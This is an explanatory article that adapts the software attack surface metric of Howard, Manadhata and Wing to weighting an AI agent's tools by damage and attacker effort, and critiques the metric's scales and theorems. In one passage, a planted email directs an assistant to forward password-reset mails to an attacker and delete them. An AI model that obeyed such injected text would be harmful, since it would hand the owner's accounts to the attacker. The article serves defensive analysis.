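# Weighting an AI agent's tools by damage potential: the software attack surface metric as a model

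## Attack surfaces, AI agents and their tools

An attack surface is the part of a computer system that an attacker can reach and use against it. Security engineers have measured attack surfaces since 2003, mostly on operating systems and servers. In a much-cited measure by Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, the weight of each exposed part is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort needed to gain access to it.

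AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing a tool, calling it and reading the result. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading mail, deleting a file or running a command. An attacker could do a great deal of harm with some tools and almost none with others, so whoever runs an agent would like to know how much harm each one could do.

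### What engineers count, and why

A file and printer sharing program on a home computer, for example, lets other machines in the house open documents and print. The program listens on network ports, and each port is a channel, a means by which outsiders connect. Functions (programmers call them methods) behind the ports accept print jobs and incoming files. These are entry points, because data enters the system through them. The functions that send files back are exit points. The shared folder is an untrusted data item, a stored item that both the system and an attacker can read or write. The attack surface is the subset of these methods, channels and data items that an attacker can use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *attack surface* more loosely in its glossary, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker could get in, change something or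 take data out.

*Attack Surface* (2004), by Microsoft's Michael Howard, describes how the company handled the sharing ports when it turned on the Windows XP firewall. Closing them would have broken a huge number of home networks, so Microsoft left them open only to machines on the same local network. Sharing worked as before, and any bugs in the code remained, but a stranger on the internet could no longer reach them.

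In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing gave several reasons not to measure security by counting known bugs. A bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs, which may include the one an attacker eventually uses. It also treats all bugs alike, though some are easier to exploit and some do more damage. Counting published security warnings instead ignores how the owner has set up the machine.

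Exposed features, by contrast, can be counted before anyone finds a flaw in them. Howard (2003) argued in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* that nobody can predict next year's flaws, but an attacker cannot attack a feature that is not running. He later gave the example of a flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2004 in an obsolete encryption protocol. Both Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 contained the faulty code. Windows 2000 web servers with encryption switched on ran the protocol by default and urgently needed the fix. Windows Server 2003 had the protocol switched off, so the flaw did not affect it by default.

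This kind of count measures only exposure. Howard compares it to banks, which will always attract attacks, but that doesn't mean every bank has a flaw that lets attackers in.

Even the first version of the idea used weights. Howard, who applied it to seven configurations of Windows, gave each kind of feature a number from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. His reasons for a high number mixed two things, how readily a feature invites attack and how much damage follows. Manadhata and Wing later separated them:

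- **Damage potential** is the harm an attacker can do by using a resource. Howard describes a flaw in a reporting program that let attackers read and delete files. Where the program ran under an account with few rights, the same flaw let them read files but not delete them.
- **Attacker effort** is what an attacker must spend to be able to use the resource. A function open to anonymous visitors costs less to reach than one behind a login.

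The weight of a resource is its damage-effort ratio, which is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. The weighted attack surface is the sum of the weights of all exposed resources.

### One phrase, several meanings

Security researchers do not all mean this by "attack surface". In *Attack Surface Definitions* (2018), Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues searched five academic databases up to mid-2016 and found 1,433 items. After removing duplicates, screening titles and abstracts, and adding 22 works that other papers had cited for a definition, they had 644. Two of them sorted these independently, with high agreement. They found that 459 papers (71%) used the phrase without defining it or citing a definition, 86 cited a definition, and 48 gave their own. The other 51 proved irrelevant on full reading, and excluding them raises that first share to 77%.

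On its own that figure is not damning. As Theisen and colleagues point out, security papers often use "vulnerability" without a citation too. The trouble is that the definitions they did find disagree. They took the 19 defining papers that others had cited at least once and sorted them into six themes. The attack surface could be:

- the methods, channels and data in a system
- the ways an adversary could do damage
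- the paths along which data and control flow
- a list of attackable features
- the barriers an attacker must get past
- the vulnerabilities within reach

These definitions conflict. A program with no vulnerabilities has no attack surface under the last definition, but the lack of vulnerabilities doesn't reduce its attack surface under the first. If the attack surface consists of the barriers, a larger one is better.

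Manadhata and Wing's 2011 paper was the most cited source, with 43 citations, yet even it falls under two of the themes. Their formal definition of an attack surface, as the methods, channels and data items an attacker can use, is the useful one for weighting tools because one can list and score all three.

Writers on AI agents also use the term "attack surface" loosely. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, use it for a taxonomy of routes into an agent, including prompts, retrieved documents, tools, memory and other agents. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses it for the number of medium- or high-risk tools the agent can see at a given step.

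### An email assistant

A language model without tools can only produce text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the user of such a model gets a list of steps and carries them out by hand. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the surrounding software that equips it with tools.

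Suppose an email assistant has tools to search the mailbox and to read, forward and delete messages. Its owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The surrounding software sends the model this request and a list of the tools, with each tool's name, description and inputs. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, for example to read message 12. The software runs the tool and adds the text of message 12 to the model's input. The model then chooses the next step, and the loop repeats until the summary is done.

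The software must show the mail provider a credential, such as a password or an access token, to prove that it may act on this mailbox. The tools can do no more there than the credential permits.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer tools to AI agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, and the company's own directory listed over 950 servers. Three provisions in the Model Context Protocol specification matter for anyone who wants to score tools:

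- The list of tools may depend on the credential presented, so the same server can expose different tools to different agents.
- A human able to refuse tool calls is a recommendation and not a requirement.
- Agent software must distrust a server's own notes on how its tools behave, unless it trusts the server. A tool that its maker labels harmless has not thereby earned a low weight.

*Agentic Email* reproduces an example by the software developer Simon Willison, in which an attacker sends the owner an email addressed to the assistant. In it, the attacker claims that Simon wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from his inbox. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to make it act on the attacker's behalf. The assistant receives the planted text alongside the owner's real request. If the model fails to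 distinguish the two, it will forward the reset emails and delete them from the inbox, and the attacker can use them to take over the owner's other accounts.

The attacker needed only an email address to write to, not a password or a programming error. In attack surface terms, the inbox is an untrusted data item, the reading tool is an entry point and the forwarding tool is an exit point. Whether the attack works on a given try depends on the model, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

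The harm a successful attack does depends heavily on the agent's tools. *Agentic Email* also describes a more cautious setup in which the agent can read mail but has no internet connection, and writes proposed replies to a plain text file for a person to review. Some risk remains, but a planted message can no longer make the agent forward anything.

### Ranking tools and comparing agents

An agent with 40 tools can be less dangerous than one with 20 if all 40 only look things up and one of the 20 can wire money. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* acknowledges that its own tool count treats transferring funds and updating a calendar event as equally severe, so it also reports a weighted count.

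*Recursive Governance* (2026) weights tools by class: 0.5 for a tool that only reads internal data, 1 for one that only reads from an outside service, 2.5 for one that makes reversible changes and 5 for one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer. Many low-weight tools can still add up to a high score. Forty internal look-up tools total 20, the same as four tools that wire money. To address this, *Recursive Governance* caps the contribution of tools and treats their breadth and severity separately, so that a read-only indexing agent with dozens of connections does not reach the top risk tier just because of the number of connections.

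Weighting a wire transfer ten times as heavily as a database query, rather than three times or a thousand, requires a reason. Software security has been weighting exposed features for two decades. Whether it has a method that can supply such weights depends partly on what kind of numbers the weights are.

The finishing positions of runners in a race form an ordinal scale, which shows only their order. The runner in fourth place did not necessarily take twice as long as the runner in second, and the sum of their positions has no useful meaning. Finishing times form a ratio scale, on which sums and ratios are meaningful. A runner who finishes in forty minutes took twice as long as one who finishes in twenty, and the times of a relay team's runners add up to the team's time.

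Grades of harm usually rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action an agent took under attack on a scale from L0 to L6. Creating a draft is L2, deleting a file beyond recovery is L3, giving another party standing access to a file is L5, and sending content out and then deleting the record of it is L6. The order looks sensible, but it doesn't imply that L6 is twice as bad as L3.

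These grades could be applied to an agent's tools by scoring each tool on the worst action it allows. If agent A has two tools at grade 3 and agent B has one at grade 5, the totals are 6 and 5, so A looks more dangerous. But the grades express only an order, and renumbering the top two as 10 and 12, so that grade 5 becomes 10, preserves that order. The totals are then 6 and 10, and B looks more dangerous. In any agent that has both, a grade-5 tool still ranks above a grade-3 tool under any numbering that keeps the grades in order.

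Weights have two possible uses, which need different evidence. One is to rank the tools within a single agent, to decide which to remove or put behind a human confirmation. Evidence that the higher-ranked tools do more harm when an attacker misuses them, or are easier to misuse, is enough for this. People also find relative judgements easier to make, and Howard and colleagues note that security analysts are more willing to rank threats than to give them absolute numbers.

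The other use is to compare two agents by their totals, as a buyer might when choosing between two assistants. This requires numbers that can meaningfully be added, and evidence that agents with higher totals come to more harm. Howard and colleagues were wary of their own totals for Windows and preferred to compare counts type by type. A system with many features of one type and none of another can have the same total as a system with the reverse, though the two are open to quite different attacks. They also called it a big mistake to compare Windows with Linux in this way, since both the features and the threats differ. Howard added that a manufacturer could lower its score by routing several functions through one point. This is easy to do with agents, because replacing dozens of narrow tools with a single tool that runs arbitrary commands lowers a plain count.

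Ranking tools avoids these problems only when each tool has a single grade. If one tool has damage 3 and effort 1, and another has damage 5 and effort 2, dividing damage by effort ranks the first tool higher, 3 to 2.5. Renumbering the higher damage grade as 10 keeps the grades in the same order but ranks the second tool higher, 5 to 3. Manadhata and Wing's weight also divides damage by effort, so a ranking based on it depends on how the grades are numbered.

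## Theory: how the metric is defined and what is proved about it

Manadhata and Wing first tried Howard's method on four versions of Linux, as they describe in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011). Howard had based his weights on his knowledge of Windows and left no instructions for weighting other systems. Manadhata and Wing found no systematic way to choose weights for Linux, so they sorted its features into 14 kinds and counted every feature equally. They then looked for a method that would not need an expert on each system.

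In *An Attack Surface Metric* (2005), Manadhata and Wing set out to measure a system's "attackability", the likelihood that an attack on it will succeed. In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (2007), Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing built a mathematical model and proved two theorems about it. The 2011 work tightened the definitions and added a third theorem.

### The system and its surroundings

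The model treats a program as an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a set of states and moves to another by performing an action. The states are the values of the program's variables, and the actions are its methods. Manadhata and Wing use input/output automata, which have three kinds of action:

- input actions, which something outside the program triggers and which bring data in
- output actions, which the program performs by itself and which send data out
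- internal actions, which the program also performs by itself but which outsiders cannot see

Every action has a precondition, which must be true before the action can happen, and a postcondition, which is true afterwards. For example, a web server's method for showing an account page might have the precondition that the visitor has logged in and the postcondition that the visitor has received the page.

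The program's environment has three parts. The first is the user, who is the attacker. The second is the data store, which holds items such as files, cookies and database records. The third is the other systems the program interacts with, such as a directory server that keeps the web server's list of accounts.

These are all automata too. Two automata interact when one has an output action with the same name as an input action of the other. They perform the action together, and data passes from the first to the second. Running the whole arrangement produces a sequence of actions, which Manadhata and Wing call a schedule.

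### Ways in and ways out

A direct entry point is an input action of the program that matches an output action of the user, the data store or another system. This covers methods the attacker calls, methods that read a file, and methods that send a request to another system and receive the response. The web server's login method is one example.

An indirect entry point is an internal action that receives outside data through another action. For example, the login method might pass the visitor's password to a checking method deeper in the program. The checking method is an indirect entry point if the login method's postcondition implies the checking method's precondition, so that the checking method can run after the login method, and the same data item appears in both conditions. The definition is recursive, so a third method that receives the password from the checking method also counts.

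The recursion matters for AI agents because once an agent has read outside text with one tool, the model can copy parts of that text into the inputs of any other tool. Nearly every tool the agent has then becomes an indirect entry point.

Exit points are the counterpart of entry points. A direct exit point is an output action that matches an input action of something in the environment, such as a method that writes to a log file. An indirect exit point is an internal action that sends data to another exit point.

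A channel is a variable that appears in the precondition of at least one direct entry or exit point, because nobody outside the system can reach these methods without a connection. An untrusted data item is one that persists between runs of the program and that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes. Data that an attacker passes in a single call doesn't count separately, since the entry point that receives it already counts.

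The attack surface is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is the set of entry and exit points, C the set of channels and I the set of untrusted data items. All three depend on the environment, so the same program can have different attack surfaces in different environments.

### Damage and effort

Manadhata and Wing judge damage potential and effort from six attributes, two for each kind of resource:

| Resource | Damage potential | Attacker effort |
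|---|---|---|
| Method | Privilege the method runs with | Access rights needed to call it |
| Channel | Protocol | Access rights needed to connect |
| Untrusted data item | Type of item | Access rights needed to read or write it |

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a method gains the privilege the method runs with. If the method runs as root, the Unix account with power over the whole machine, the attacker gains that power too. A raw network socket can carry any bytes, while some other protocols restrict what can pass. A file can contain a program, unlike an entry in the Windows registry, which is a database of settings.

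At first, the model needs only a ranking of levels, such as root above an ordinary account. One resource ranks above another if it allows more damage for no more effort, or takes less effort for no less damage. The rule doesn't rank two resources if one allows more damage but also takes more effort. For example, a root method open only to administrators ranks neither above nor below a low-privilege method open to everyone.

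The model uses a method's precondition to represent the attacker's effort. To call the method, the attacker must already hold at least the access rights it requires, so requiring fewer rights makes the precondition weaker and easier to satisfy. The postcondition represents damage by guaranteeing the attacker a benefit at least equal to the method's damage potential, so a higher damage potential makes the postcondition stronger.

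The same reasoning supports combining damage potential and effort in a ratio. A method that leaves the attacker with high privilege lets them use many other methods, so more actions can follow it in a schedule. A method that requires few access rights can also follow more actions itself. Manadhata and Wing conclude that a method with a higher damage-effort ratio can appear in more schedules, and so in more potential attacks. They liken the ratio to a cost-benefit calculation by the attacker, who may accept more effort in return for root privilege.

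The argument gives a good reason for the weight to rise with damage and fall with effort, but not for dividing one by the other. Damage minus effort would behave the same way, and so would the square of damage divided by effort. The numbers also don't come from counting schedules. If four methods can precede a given method and ten can follow it, it appears in the middle of 40 three-step sequences, regardless of the grades someone assigned to its privilege and access rights.

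### Three sums and expected risk

To measure a system, an analyst lists the resources in each of the three sets, works out the damage-effort ratio (der) of each one and adds up the ratios set by set:

⟨ Σ der(m) over M, Σ der(c) over C, Σ der(d) over I ⟩

A method with damage 5 and effort 1 adds 5 to the sum for methods, and one with damage 5 and effort 5 adds 1. Manadhata and Wing keep the sums for methods, channels and data separate when they compare systems, and let the buyer decide which matters most. Combining them into a single total would also require deciding how much a channel counts relative to a method.

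Manadhata and Wing justify the sums by analogy with risk analysis, where the expected harm from a set of events is Σ p(e) × C(e), the probability of each event times its consequence. Here the events are attacks through each resource, and the consequence is the damage-effort ratio. The probability p(m) is the chance that method m contains a flaw an attacker can exploit. For a channel or data item, it is the chance of such a flaw in the method that handles the data. These probabilities are hard to estimate, and a method with no known flaw may have an undiscovered one, so Manadhata and Wing set every probability to 1, which leaves only the sums of the ratios.

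This assumption is conservative, as they say, in the sense that no realistic set of probabilities could give a higher total. But a buyer who wants to know which of two systems carries more risk can't find out by comparing their upper limits.

The metric's comparisons depend on the assumption that the probabilities are equal, not on the value 1. Setting every probability to 0.1 would shrink all the totals tenfold and leave every comparison unchanged. But suppose one method has a ratio of 5 and a 10% chance of an exploitable flaw, and another has a ratio of 3 and a 50% chance. The metric ranks the first method higher, 5 to 3, although its expected harm is 0.5 against 1.5 for the second. The owner of an AI agent has an advantage here, because experimenters can estimate the counterpart of p for a tool by measuring the attack success rate.

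The analogy also gives the ratio a second meaning. Elsewhere in the same work, Manadhata and Wing treat a resource's weight as a sign of how likely attackers are to use it, but in the risk formula the weight is the consequence if they do. A likely attack can have minor consequences, since attackers may constantly use an easy method that gains them very little.

In *Formal Analysis of Security Metrics and Risk*, Krautsevich, Martinelli and Yautsiukhin treat probability and damage as separate factors. For each type of attacker and each attack, they multiply the probability that the attacker chooses the attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it does. They then add up the results over all attacks and attacker types.

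Effort also works differently in their formula. A fixed cost, such as the price of a special tool, determines which attacks an attacker can attempt. A variable cost, usually time, raises the chance of success. Effort therefore changes the probabilities but not the damage, which seems closer to how attacks work than dividing damage by effort.

### What the theorems prove

Manadhata and Wing define a potential attack on a system as any schedule that includes at least one of the system's input or output actions. This very broad definition doesn't require harm, so it includes an ordinary login. It also includes an exchange between the web server and the directory server that doesn't involve the attacker.

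One attack surface is larger than another if each of its three sets contains the other's corresponding set and at least one has an extra element. The first theorem is that if two systems, A and B, differ only in their attack surfaces and A's is larger, then every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one more (attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B)).

Suppose a new version of the web server adds a method for uploading files and changes nothing else. The new version can still do everything the old version could do in a given state, so every old schedule remains possible. The upload method is an entry point, so something outside the server can trigger it, and by the model's assumptions, every action is possible in at least one state the system can reach. The new version must therefore have a schedule that includes an upload, and the old version cannot produce that schedule.

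The same reasoning applies to an indirect entry point, because some direct entry point leads to it. It also applies to an extra channel, because by definition some entry or exit point requires that channel. The proof for an extra data item is similar.

Another theorem brings in the weights. A has a larger attack surface *measurement* than B in either of two cases:

- A has extra resources, and every resource they share counts for at least as much in A.
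- They have the same resources, at least one counts for more in A, and none counts for less.

In both cases every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing had covered the remaining shared resources with the phrase "everything else being equal". The 2011 definition states the condition for each resource.

The proof works by substitution. Suppose that only administrators can call the download method on B, while any logged-in visitor can call it on A. Take a schedule on B in which the attacker calls this method partway through. An attacker with enough access to call B's version can also call A's and gains at least as much by doing so, so the next step is still possible. A's version can therefore replace B's wherever it occurs, and the schedule still works.

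The remaining theorem shows that the "larger measurement" relation is transitive. If version 3 of a product has a larger measurement than version 2, and version 2 has a larger measurement than version 1, then version 3 has a larger measurement than version 1.

Manadhata and Wing's first and second results prove that A's set of potential attacks contains the other system's. They describe these results as showing that A has a larger *number* of potential attacks, which is a slight overstatement. The theorem about weights allows the two sets to be identical. And if a system can repeat an action indefinitely, it has infinitely many schedules, so the number of attacks may not differ even when one set contains the other.

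The theorem also requires the systems to be otherwise the same. Suppose a new version of a payment program requires a one-time code before every payment. The method that receives the code takes in outside data, so it is an entry point, and the attack surface grows. But the check blocks payments that the old version would have made. Because some old schedules are no longer possible, the theorem doesn't apply, and the larger attack surface is not evidence against this kind of safeguard.

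The theorem does apply when the owner of an email assistant removes the delete tool and changes nothing else. Any harmful sequence of calls that is still possible was possible before, and the sequences that delete messages are gone. The model's unpredictability doesn't matter, provided it could already have made any of the remaining calls, because the theorem concerns which sequences are possible, not how often they happen. For the same reason, the owner can't use the theorem to work out how much safer the assistant has become.

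### When neither system contains the other

Two email assistants from different companies, like most products people choose between, will probably each have tools that the other lacks. Neither can produce a schedule that uses a tool only the other has, so neither one's set of potential attacks contains the other's. The theorems don't cover such a pair, so the comparison depends entirely on the numbers.

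The numbers are needed only in cases the theorems don't cover. If A has everything B has, and no shared resource counts for less in A, then each of A's three sums is at least as high as B's, and at least one is higher. This holds for any positive numbers that respect the agreed order of privileges and access rights.

A larger set of possible attacks doesn't necessarily mean more risk either. Krautsevich and colleagues count attacks more strictly than Manadhata and Wing do, including only sequences that achieve an attacker's goal without superfluous steps, but they find that even this count has only the weakest of four possible relations to risk. Adding one attack while everything else stays fixed raises the risk, or leaves it unchanged if no attacker has the resources to carry it out. If several attacks appear or disappear at once, the count alone can't predict the effect on risk, which depends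 on how likely and how damaging each attack is.

Even the result for a single attack looks too strong. In the paper's own formula, the probabilities that an attacker chooses each available attack add up to 1, so a new attack that attackers sometimes choose must lower the probability of some others. If those others are more damaging, the expected loss can fall.

### Do the sums form a ratio scale?

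Manadhata and Wing accept that comparing systems by containment gives only an ordinal scale, but they describe the three sums as a ratio scale that shows how much larger one attack surface is than another.

The claim depends on what the numeric grades mean. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) gives a rule for choosing them. If an attacker can do three times as much damage with one privilege as with another, the first should have a grade three times as high. If the grades for both damage and effort met this standard, their ratios would be meaningful.

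There is little sign that the actual numbers meet this requirement. Manadhata and Wing call the exact choice of numbers subjective and say they cannot automate it. In measuring two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues gave root a 5 and an ordinary logged-in user a 3. Read as a ratio, these numbers mean that someone who controls the entire machine can do only two-thirds more damage than someone who controls one user's account. That is hard to believe, and the numbers seem only to rank the privileges by potential damage.

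Effort also poses a problem at the bottom of the scale, because an anonymous visitor needs no special access rights. The effort of acquiring them is therefore zero, and dividing by it would make the ratio infinite, so the measurements use 1 instead. The work that even an anonymous attack takes could justify a nonzero value, but access rights don't measure that work.

Protocols and data types had no natural order to use for assigning damage values. In these measurements, they all received the same value, 1.

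Manadhata and colleagues also tested how much the choice of numbers matters. They kept the levels of privilege and access rights in the same order but varied the gaps between them from 1 to 20. For the methods of the two file-transfer servers, this was enough to reverse the result:

| Privilege values, lowest to highest | Access-rights values, lowest to highest | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|---|
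| 3, 5, 7 | 1, 18, 35 | 349.7 | 444.6 |
| 3, 20, 37 | 1, 7, 13 | 1,785.3 | 1,672.1 |

The reversal comes largely from the middle privilege level. ProFTPD runs many of its methods under a special account at that level, while Wu-FTPD runs most of its methods at the lowest. The middle level has less than twice the weight of the lowest in the first row and nearly seven times its weight in the second. Wu-FTPD always had the higher total with privilege gaps of 1 or 2, and ProFTPD always did with gaps of 15 or more. Two mail servers, by contrast, kept their order under almost every choice because one had far more entry and exit points than the other.

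On a ratio scale, the ratios between values would be fixed, but here they were free to vary. Manadhata and colleagues advise users to choose medium gaps for privileges and medium or large ones for access rights, so that both affect the result. This is a reasonable way to keep one factor from dominating the other, but it doesn't connect the numbers to measured damage. The ratio-scale claim rests on an assumption about the numbers that nobody has shown to be true.

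The choice of numbers matters less for ranking the tools of a single agent. It can change the order of two tools only when the more damaging one is also harder to misuse.

### Restrictions on use

Manadhata and Wing compare only similar systems in the same environment, where "similar" means versions of one product or products that do the same job. They give an example in which one extremely dangerous entry point scores lower than a thousand minor ones, but set it aside because they don't expect such lopsided pairs among similar systems.

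They also count only technical damage, such as gaining a higher privilege, and not monetary losses, although they say the framework could include them. For an AI agent, this leaves out much of what an owner cares about. A tool that can pay out $10 and one that can pay out $10 million may run under the same account and so have the same privilege.

The model also leaves out the attacker's skill, computing power and other resources, and treats an attacker as a set of possible attacks. Developers can therefore measure a design without guessing who will attack it. But a method that only a government agency could exploit gets the same weight as one a beginner could exploit, if both require the same access rights and run with the same privilege. Krautsevich and colleagues, by contrast, give each type of attacker a goal, a level of skill and a budget.

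Some attacks fall outside the model. Manadhata and Wing mention side channels, through which an attacker learns secrets indirectly, for example from how long a calculation takes. They also mention attacks by one user on others, such as a program that copies itself until the machine has no capacity left for anyone else.

The model has only one user, the attacker. An email assistant, however, serves an honest owner while reading mail the attacker wrote. That mail can count as part of the model's data store, but the owner would have to count as one of the "other systems". The model also doesn't distinguish a tool call that carries out the owner's wishes from one that carries out the attacker's.

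## Measurements of ordinary software and tests against real attacks

An attack surface score is worth having if attackers target high-scoring software more often or do more harm when they attack it. Researchers have scored operating systems, file-transfer and mail servers, and one large business product, but they have rarely checked the scores against real attacks. Most of the useful evidence comes from studies of other questions.

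### Windows and Linux

Howard scored seven configurations of Windows on 17 kinds of exposed feature, such as open network sockets, guest accounts and files that anyone can change. Howard and colleagues added three more to cover web and mail programs that run scripts or small programs from outside, and published totals for five configurations.

An open socket counts 1.0 in this scheme. A service, a program that runs in the background, starts at 0.4. It gains 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so a service with both counts 2.1, more than two sockets. The total is the sum of every instance of every kind. Because each kind counts separately, a socket opened by a service with administrator rights adds no more than one opened by an ordinary user's service, even though it is more dangerous.

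Windows NT 4.0 with IIS, Microsoft's web server, scored 598.3. Following Microsoft's security checklist for this setup, which involved disabling services, deleting unneeded accounts and tightening file permissions, lowered the score to 395.4. Windows 2000, which came with IIS switched on, went from 342.2 to 305.1 with its own checklist.

Howard and colleagues compared the scores with the outbreaks of Code Red and Nimda, two worms (programs that spread on their own from machine to machine). NT 4.0 machines were at far greater risk with IIS than without it, and Code Red did not infect machines whose owners had followed the checklists. Many Windows 2000 users whose machines were infected did not know they were running IIS, including one of the three researchers.

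This fits the scores within each version of Windows, but not across versions. NT 4.0 still scored 395.4 after the checklist, well above the 342.2 of Windows 2000 as shipped, yet Code Red infected Windows 2000 and not NT 4.0. The worm needed one faulty component of the web server, and whether strangers could reach that component mattered more than the hundreds of points from everything else. Howard and colleagues advised against relying on the totals, and this is a good example of why. They also scored the systems after the outbreaks, so even the agreement within versions is not a successful prediction.

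Manadhata and Wing (2004), in *Measuring a System's Attack Surface*, turned to Linux. They took their 14 kinds of feature from a public list of known vulnerabilities. Their method called for a "payoff" between 0 and 1 for each kind, to reflect how likely attackers are to use it, and they suggested that a more sophisticated version could base it on damage, for instance the cost of repairing the system. They never assigned the numbers. They also had to drop three kinds that they could not count on every machine, which left 11. Four of these show the pattern:

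| Feature | Debian | Red Hat, as shipped | Red Hat, university version | University version after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sockets | 15 | 12 | 40 | 41 |
| Services running as root | 21 | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Local user accounts | 21 | 25 | 33 | 34 |
| Files anyone can change | 7 | 7 | 21 | 37 |

Red Hat had the higher count in five of the 11 kinds, Debian in one (open sockets), and they tied in the other five. Manadhata and Wing concluded that Red Hat was more exposed, which agreed with Debian's reputation as the safer system. But strangers can reach open sockets over a network. Without weights, every kind counts equally, so the five small differences against Red Hat decided the result.

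The university version raises a similar problem. Staff at Carnegie Mellon had replaced several standard services with versions that use stronger authentication and encryption. People considered these safer, but each still counted as one service. A score also describes a running system on the day someone measures it, and ordinary use can change it. The last column records the same installation after a graduate student had used it for three months. The number of files open to everyone had risen from 21 to 37, though nobody had set out to expose anything.

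### Two mail servers

Manadhata and Wing tested the damage-effort ratio more fully on Courier and Cyrus, two free programs that store mail and let users read it from other machines. The metric is only for comparing similar systems, and these two do the same job. They searched the source code for methods that receive or send data, and watched the servers run to find their channels and files.

They scored privilege as 5 for root, 4 for a special account that Cyrus runs under, and 3 for an ordinary logged-in user. They scored access rights as 1 if anyone can call the method, 3 if the caller must log in, and 4 if the caller must be a mail server administrator.

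| Server | Method runs as | Who can call it | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root (5) | anyone (1) | 45 | 5.00 | 225.00 |
| Courier | root (5) | logged-in user (3) | 31 | 1.67 | 51.67 |
| Courier | logged-in user (3) | logged-in user (3) | 141 | 1.00 | 141.00 |
| Cyrus | special account (4) | anyone (1) | 66 | 4.00 | 264.00 |
| Cyrus | special account (4) | logged-in user (3) | 33 | 1.33 | 44.00 |
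| Cyrus | special account (4) | administrator (4) | 35 | 1.00 | 35.00 |

Courier's methods therefore score 45 × (5/1) + 31 × (5/3) + 141 × (3/3) = 417.67, and Cyrus's score 343.00.

Because of the weights, the root methods that anyone can call account for more than half of Courier's score, though they make up only about a fifth of its entry and exit points. If its developers could make those 45 methods run as an ordinary user, the methods would contribute 135 instead of 225, and Courier's total would fall to 327.67, below that of Cyrus. A plain count of methods would not change. The metric is most useful to developers in cases like this, where it leads to a specific repair.

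Channels and files are simpler to score because every protocol and file type has a damage value of 1, so only effort varies. Courier has two channels open to anyone and one that requires a local account, which has an effort grade of 4, so its total is 1 + 1 + 1/4 = 2.25. Cyrus has one more open channel, for a total of 3.25. Among Courier's files, 74 require root access (grade 5), 13 require a login (grade 3) and 53 are open to everyone (grade 1), so the sum is 74/5 + 13/3 + 53/1 = 72.13. For Cyrus, the sum is 50/5 + 26/4 + 50/1 = 66.50.

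The measurements for methods, channels and data are (417.67, 2.25, 72.13) for Courier and (343.00, 3.25, 66.50) for Cyrus. Courier is larger on methods and data and Cyrus on channels, so a buyer has to decide how much channels matter relative to the other two. Adding the three numbers would give channels little weight without anyone having chosen that weight. One root method that anyone can call adds 5 to Courier's score, more than twice as much as all its channels together.

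Courier scored higher than Cyrus on methods under almost every choice of grades in the sensitivity analysis, but the order can reverse. If the privilege grades stay the same but the access-rights grades become 1, 18 and 35, methods that require a login add very little to the scores, and Courier falls to about 257 and Cyrus to about 275. Cyrus has more methods open to anyone, 66 against 45, and these now make up nearly all of its score. Analysts who disagree about how serious an obstacle a login is could reasonably choose different servers.

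These totals also cover only *direct* entry and exit points. The true totals are higher by an unknown amount, which may differ between the two servers. The measurements therefore don't show how the metric behaves for an AI agent, because nearly all of an agent's tools are indirect entry points.

### Business software with one privilege level

In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications* (2008), Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing applied the metric to software from SAP, then the world's largest maker of business software. After talking to six product groups, they chose a core component of NetWeaver, the platform on which SAP's business applications run. The component opened one network socket and used no stored data items, so they only had to score its methods.

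All of NetWeaver's code ran with the same privilege, so grading damage by privilege would have given every method the same grade. Those grades would not have helped developers decide what to fix. The owner of an AI agent whose tools all use one account would have the same problem.

The solution, set out by Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, was to grade damage by where a method's data comes from. SAP had already drawn up a list of possible attacks on the component and rated the severity of each. The researchers noted which source of input each attack requires, and averaged the severity ratings for each source:

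| Source of input | Average severity | Damage value |
|---|---|---|
| Another system | 1 | 1 |
| Stored data | 3 | 18 |
| Parameter supplied by the caller | 5 | 35 |

The last column spaces the values further apart. Their earlier sensitivity analysis suggested a gap of 3 to 14 between neighbouring damage levels, so they added the midpoint, 8.5, for each point of severity above 1. Stored data, for example, gets 1 + (3 − 1) × 8.5 = 18. For effort, they gave 1 to public methods and 18 to internal ones, which only other parts of the platform can call.

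A method that has two parameters and calls three methods of another system has a damage value of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. Its ratio is 73/1 = 73 if it is public and 73/18, or about 4, if it is internal.

Using a list of feared attacks in place of privilege may be the most useful idea in the SAP work for anyone scoring an agent, even though it seems like a small change.

 It brings in the judgement of people who know the product and know which attacks would hurt.

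The numbers are less convincing. Manadhata and colleagues describe the damage values as proportional to severity, but the value for a severity of 5 is 35 times the value for a severity of 1. Damage also grows with the number of inputs, so a method that takes ten harmless settings gets 350, while one that takes a single dangerous command gets 35.

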